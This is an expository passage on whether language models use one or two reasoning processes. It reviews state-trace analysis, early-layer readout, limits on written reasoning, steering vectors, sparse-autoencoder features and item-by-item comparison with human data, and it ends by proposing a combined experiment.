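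When Network B answers at once, it gets 80 percent of obscure facts right but only 20 percent of strongly tempting puzzles. After reasoning, it gets 84 percent of the facts and 95 percent of the puzzles. On a plot of accuracy after reasoning against immediate accuracy, no rising curve passes through both points, so at least two hidden quantities must be at work. They need not be two processes. Network B might run one process throughout, and rereading its own notes might not help when it lacks a fact.

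Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, applied this analysis to 16 tests from nine papers that Evans and Stanovich had cited as experimental evidence for two kinds of thinking. The papers reported standard deviations for three of the tests, and one curve was enough for all three. For the other 13, Stephens and colleagues had to assume one. Six of those tests rejected the single curve with an assumed standard deviation of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, but none did with 0.20 or 0.30. Comparable studies had found values of about 0.15 to 0.25, so 0.10 is optimistically low.

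The results of De Neys's load experiment fitted a single curve at every assumed value. So did those of a 2005 experiment in which time pressure had made people more influenced by belief and less by logic. The ranking of the four types of argument by how often people accepted them was nearly the same with and without the deadline, so people could have judged every argument by one overall feeling of strength, to which both belief and logic contributed.

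These results remove much of the support for two processes, but they don't show that there is only one. Some of the experiments gave only three or four points, which leaves few chances for the order to reverse, and a test may fail to reject a single curve because it has too little data. The six possible exceptions came mainly from comparisons of logic experts with beginners and from Wason's card task under time pressure. Stephens and colleagues also reanalysed 28 papers on learning categories and found that most of the evidence for two learning systems disappeared. Russin and colleagues drew on the same category-learning research when they compared learning from the prompt with learning in the weights.

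The method works better on networks than on people because a researcher can give the same model thousands of problems under every condition. The researcher then doesn't have to guess at the noise or average over participants who may use different strategies.

### Five tests and what each explanation predicts

| Test | Two processes | One process, varying in degree | Imitation | Access to the weights |
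|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer, then slow answer | Reasoning corrects mainly conflict items, and the order of problem types changes | Every type improves and the order stays the same | Reasoning corrects puzzles that people have explained in print, but not new kinds | Not needed |
| Stopping at an early layer | The tempting answer leads until a distinct later step reverses it | The right answer gains steadily, more slowly on conflict items | Layers have no consistent relation to how long people take | Needed |
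| Limiting the written reasoning | Conflict items suffer and control items do not | All types suffer by degrees | Answers barely change | Not needed |
| Removing an internal signal | One kind of problem suffers | All kinds suffer, the harder ones more | The style changes more than the accuracy | Needed |
| Comparing items with human data | Quick answers match hurried people, slow answers match unhurried ones | The match shifts gradually with the amount of computation | The match is closest where people have written about the items | Not needed |

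### A quick answer and then a slow one

The human two-response test is easy to adapt to models. A researcher switches reasoning off and asks for the answer alone, then asks again with reasoning on. The second question should come in a fresh conversation, because a model that can read its first answer may defend it. Separate conversations can't show a single train of thought changing direction, so the researcher has to compare the shares of right and wrong answers over many repetitions. The test also needs new kinds of puzzle, since a model may remember the method for old ones.

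Existing versions of such experiments build part of the result into their design. *Thinker* (2025) trains a model to answer within a small token budget, check the answer with a larger budget and, if the check fails, work out another. This sequence comes from dual-process theory, so finding it in the trained model does not show that the stages use different kinds of computation. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) prompts models to think fast or slowly. Its prompt for slow thinking asks for analysis, reassessment, reflection and backtracking, so the two conditions differ in the kind of text the model has to write as well as its length.

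A sharper version plants an error inside the network and tests whether reasoning removes it. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) did this with the model gemma-4-26b as it tracked moving objects. Replacing the internal state for the last move changed the locations the model reported. When the model could reason in writing, it went back over the list of moves and undid the change in 38 of 39 cases. Kahneman and Evans give deliberation this corrective role. However, the list was still in the prompt, and a single process that reread it would also have recovered.

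### Early layers as a deadline

Reading a network's answer from an intermediate layer can serve the same purpose as giving a person a response deadline. Hu and colleagues used this method and found a default answer followed by a correction, but only in mid-sized models and on some kinds of question.

Stopping a network early also removes abilities that have nothing to do with reasoning. The early layers only narrow down the vocabulary, according to *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026), so a network stopped too soon may be unable to name any answer, whereas a hurried person can still speak. Control items can show where this happens. If the model cannot yet complete "The capital of France is" at layer 15, its failure on the Illinois item at that layer is not evidence that a tempting answer misled it. A state-trace plot of accuracy at the first layer where the model answers control items correctly,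 against accuracy at the last layer, would show whether conflict items merely lag behind.

### Limits on writing as a load

Since a model can reread its prompt, the closest equivalent to a memory load is a limit on the notes it can write. Researchers can run this test even on closed models by using effort settings, but they have to count the tokens, because the settings may barely change how much a model writes.

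Halimeh and colleagues describe the evidence on stronger reasoning as mixed. More reasoning can reduce bias, particularly the kind that psychologists attribute to System 1, but models at high reasoning settings still make systematic errors.

Cutting the text off has a different flaw. It exaggerates how much a model depends on long reasoning. In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) interrupted reasoning models by adding "Final Answer:" to unfinished chains. They also made the same models write more briefly from the start by changing their internal activity. At matched lengths, the brief models were right 8 to 11 percentage points more often than the interrupted ones, so interruption lowers accuracy by more than the shorter length alone would.

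A single word can also shorten the chain of reasoning. The team sorted one model's answers to 500 mathematics problems by length. The 100 shortest averaged about 260 tokens and tended to begin with "To" or "First", while the 100 longest averaged about 24,400 tokens and tended to begin with "Okay" or "Alright". When the researchers forced the reasoning to start with "To", this model's output shrank by a factor of 5.4 and that of a larger related model by a factor of 3.3. The two models kept 60 and 68 percent of their accuracy, respectively.

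This looks like a switch between two modes, but "To" may simply bring back the style of earlier training, since DeepSeek made both models by training Qwen models on long texts written by DeepSeek-R1. The imitation hypothesis would predict such a switch, at least in style. The fall in accuracy suggests that the longer texts also helped the models answer correctly.

### Finding a signal and changing it

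The most direct test is to look for a signal inside the network that differs between fast and slow processing, then add or remove it. If there are two processes, removing the signal for one should hurt performance only on problems that depend on that process. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) makes this kind of prediction for two other abilities. Disrupting the parts of the network that recall facts should impair recall but not reasoning, and disrupting the parts that reason should do the opposite.

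Most studies of this kind use a steering vector. To make one, a researcher averages the network's activations at some layer over many examples of one kind, then subtracts the average over many examples of another kind. Adding this vector to the activations while the network runs pushes it towards the first kind, and subtracting it pushes it towards the second.

**Reasoning and memory.** Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed such a vector from questions that need reasoning ("What is the answer of (5+2)\*3?") and questions that need recall ("What is the capital city of the USA?"). They used four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Pushing Gemma 2 towards reasoning raised its score on the reasoning questions in a broad exam from 29 to 45 percent, and pushing it towards memory raised its score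 on the recall questions from 38 to 50 percent. Most other gains were smaller.

In one example, a Llama model was asked how the speed of a sound wave changes when its frequency is quadrupled. It reasoned that the speed falls to a quarter. When pushed to rely on memory instead, it correctly answered that the speed does not depend on frequency.

Pushing further in one direction along the vector improved mathematics and worsened recall, and pushing the other way did the reverse. A single adjustment therefore produced what looks like a double dissociation. If the two scores were plotted against each other, they would follow one falling curve, which, in state-trace analysis, is evidence of one hidden quantity. Questions also took intermediate positions along the vector. GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each exam question required, and in two models these ratings correlated at 0.84 and 0.75 with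 the question's position. Programming problems, which need both abilities, lay near the middle.

Some of the evidence is weaker. The push corrected 21 percent of 184 answers, but the researchers had chosen only questions that a model had answered wrongly and whose position contradicted GPT-4o's rating, so any disturbance could only have raised the score. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that one vector can separate the two kinds of question but points out that a study of one version of a model cannot show whether the vector stays the same after further training.

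**Fast and slow chains.** Lin and colleagues built their vector from short and long reasoning on the same mathematics problems. Varying its strength produced a continuous range of styles, from brisk derivations to texts full of checks and reconsideration. Slowing the models down raised accuracy by only 0.5 to 1.5 points on average. This continuous range doesn't establish that there is a single process, since blending two processes in different proportions could also produce it. Lin and colleagues did not use conflict items, so their results leave open whether the vector affects only some kinds of problem.

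The slow mode may also have several parts. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) found separate vectors for backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples, and used them to increase or reduce each behaviour in 50 new tasks. A model that backtracks more in its text does not necessarily correct more errors, so a test for two processes has to measure accuracy on conflict and control items as well as the style of the text.

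**Features of a thinking mode.** In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a model's activity when it wrote a chain of thought with its activity when they forced it to leave the chain empty. They used sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activity at any moment as a combination of a few "features" from a dictionary, here with 65,536 entries. With a chain of thought, one feature accounted for 82 percent of the 100 strongest activations on easy mathematics problems and 100 percent on hard ones. Without a chain, the leading feature accounted for 37 percent on easy problems and 100 percent on hard ones.

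Cheng and colleagues trained a separate dictionary for each mode, which makes their results weaker evidence for two kinds of processing than they seem. Two dictionaries can describe the same activity in different terms, so differences between their features may come from how the autoencoders were trained. A fair comparison would use one dictionary for both modes.

The team also suppressed the three most active features while the model was writing its chain of thought. The model's mathematical notation deteriorated, and suppressing one of the three made its text longer and more repetitive, with more remarks about its own thinking. But the team did not suppress the same features when the model answered directly, so they could not tell whether the damage was specific to slow reasoning.

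Researchers also need to check whether "reasoning features" track reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) inserted a few words associated with such features into text that contained no reasoning, and this could be enough to activate them. A feature that responds to "wait" or "therefore" may track the vocabulary of reasoning, which a model would need in order to imitate reasoning.

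The most informative experiments use arguments in which belief and logic disagree, because these conflict items have long been used in research on people. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested ten models on 1,280 arguments. It measured belief bias separately for valid and invalid arguments, so that a model that rejects nearly everything would not appear biased, and averaged the two. A score of 1 means that belief alone determines the answers. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.35 when it answered immediately and 0.10 with a chain of thought.

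The vector computed for "valid" against "invalid" verdicts pointed in a similar direction to the one for "true" against "false" statements. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.48 and 0.64, while vectors for two unrelated judgments gave values near zero. Adding the truth vector could change a model's verdict on whether an argument was valid, and adding the validity vector could change its verdict on whether a statement was true. The more similar the vectors were, the stronger the belief bias tended to be.

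In these models, believability and validity seem to feed partly into one scale, much as they do in people on the single-process view. The chain of thought reduced the bias but not the overlap between the two. The network apparently used the same process to reach its verdict with and without the chain, and the chain changed the input to that process. This supports Frankish's account of deliberation as repeated intuition better than the idea of a separate logical process. However, Bertolazzi and colleagues examined only the last token before the verdict, so a distinct process could have operated earlier in the chain.

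They suspect that models conflate the two judgments because most valid arguments in their training text also have true premises. Lampinen and colleagues propose changing the training text, which would test this. If the overlap shrank when the text contained many valid arguments with false premises, that would suggest the bias comes from what people write rather than the network's design.

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, tried to remove the bias by steering models away from the activity that accompanied belief-driven errors. In the smallest Llama model, accuracy rose from 58 to 74 percent and belief bias fell from 44 points to 6. In two medium-sized models, no fixed steering did better than no steering. Depending on its direction, steering raised accuracy on valid arguments and lowered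 it on invalid ones, or the reverse, so part of its effect was to change how readily the model answered "valid". On a test of only invalid arguments, a model that had become less likely to answer "valid" would have appeared to reason better.

The team then chose the direction of the push separately for each argument. A program found the labelled examples whose activity was most similar to the new argument's, and pushed one way if most of them were valid and the other way if not. This improved accuracy by up to 15 points, which suggests that the network's activity contained information about validity that its answers did not use. De Neys makes a similar claim about people who give the tempting answer but feel less sure of it.

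### When damage does not generalize

Removing parts of a network runs into the problems that Plaut raised. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, whose removal would make a model's text resemble that of people with a language impairment such as aphasia. It ran the search once with a task about the Cinderella story and once with a task about a sandwich. The two searches found some of the same heads, usually more than chance would predict, but only one of the 18 sets produced the intended impairment on both tasks. A researcher who finds "deliberation heads" with the bat-and-ball problem should therefore expect many of them to matter only for that problem, and needs to test them on arguments, card tasks and base rates as well.

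Comparing the size of two deficits is also difficult. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed parts of language models one at a time to see whether understanding and producing words suffered differently. It compared removals that disturbed the models equally, but still withdrew both of its summary measures. One depended on an arbitrary choice of scale, and the other resulted from a term that the two scores shared. Anyone comparing damage to fast and slow answers faces the same difficulty, and state-trace analysis avoids much of it because it does not depend on the scale.

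### Matching people item by item

The last test is whether a model's answers vary from question to question as people's do. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 258 experiments from 100 papers, mostly about common sense, with the same instructions that people had received. Many of the questions, such as who deserves the blame for an accident with several causes, have no correct answer. They are useful for detecting imitation because a model cannot match people simply by being right.

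The squared correlation between the average answers of people and of the best models was 0.59 for experiments in text, 0.58 for images and 0.43 for video. Between two halves of the human participants, it was 0.92 to 0.95. Larger and newer models matched people more closely, but the match improved much more slowly than their scores in mathematics and coding. So the models are far from perfect imitators of people, at least on these tasks. A model that gives the same answer nearly every time also differs from a population in which people disagree. To compare the spread of answers, Wu and colleagues had to ask the models to estimate it.

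*COGGYM* does not cover response times. To separate the three hypotheses, a researcher would need to compare a model's quick and slow answers with human answers given with and without a deadline. Suppose that, on the same items, the model's quick answers match those of hurried people better, and its slow answers match those of unhurried people better. Imitation would then be less plausible, because most published text does not record how long its author had to think.

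A close fit would still not show how many processes there are, because very different designs can predict people's answers about equally well. The deliberation pathway in Anthony's small network correlated at 0.82 with people's answers. A program based on a theory of mental models, with an explicit fast stage and an explicit search for counterexamples, had reached about 0.80, though on the whole set rather than on arguments held back from training.

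### A combined experiment

The tests would be more convincing together, and a researcher could run them all on an open model whose reasoning can be switched off, such as Qwen3. The researcher could write new conflict and control items of several kinds, some with invented words, measure accuracy at half a dozen lengths of reasoning, and then make a state-trace plot for each pair of lengths. If the order of the problem types never changed, there would be little reason to look for a second process.

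If it did change, the researcher could use half of the tasks to find an internal signal that tracks the change, then remove that signal on the other half. If there are two processes, performance should fall on conflict items but not on control items of the same initial difficulty. Removing random signals of the same strength would show how much damage any disturbance causes. Adding the original signal back should restore the correct answers that were lost.

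Researchers can do only the first half of this with a closed model. They can count tokens, change the effort setting and plot the scores without access to the weights, but the company may hide the full chain of thought or change the model between tests. These tests could give good evidence that one hidden quantity is not enough to explain the scores, but they would leave open whether the second is another process or something else, such as missing knowledge.
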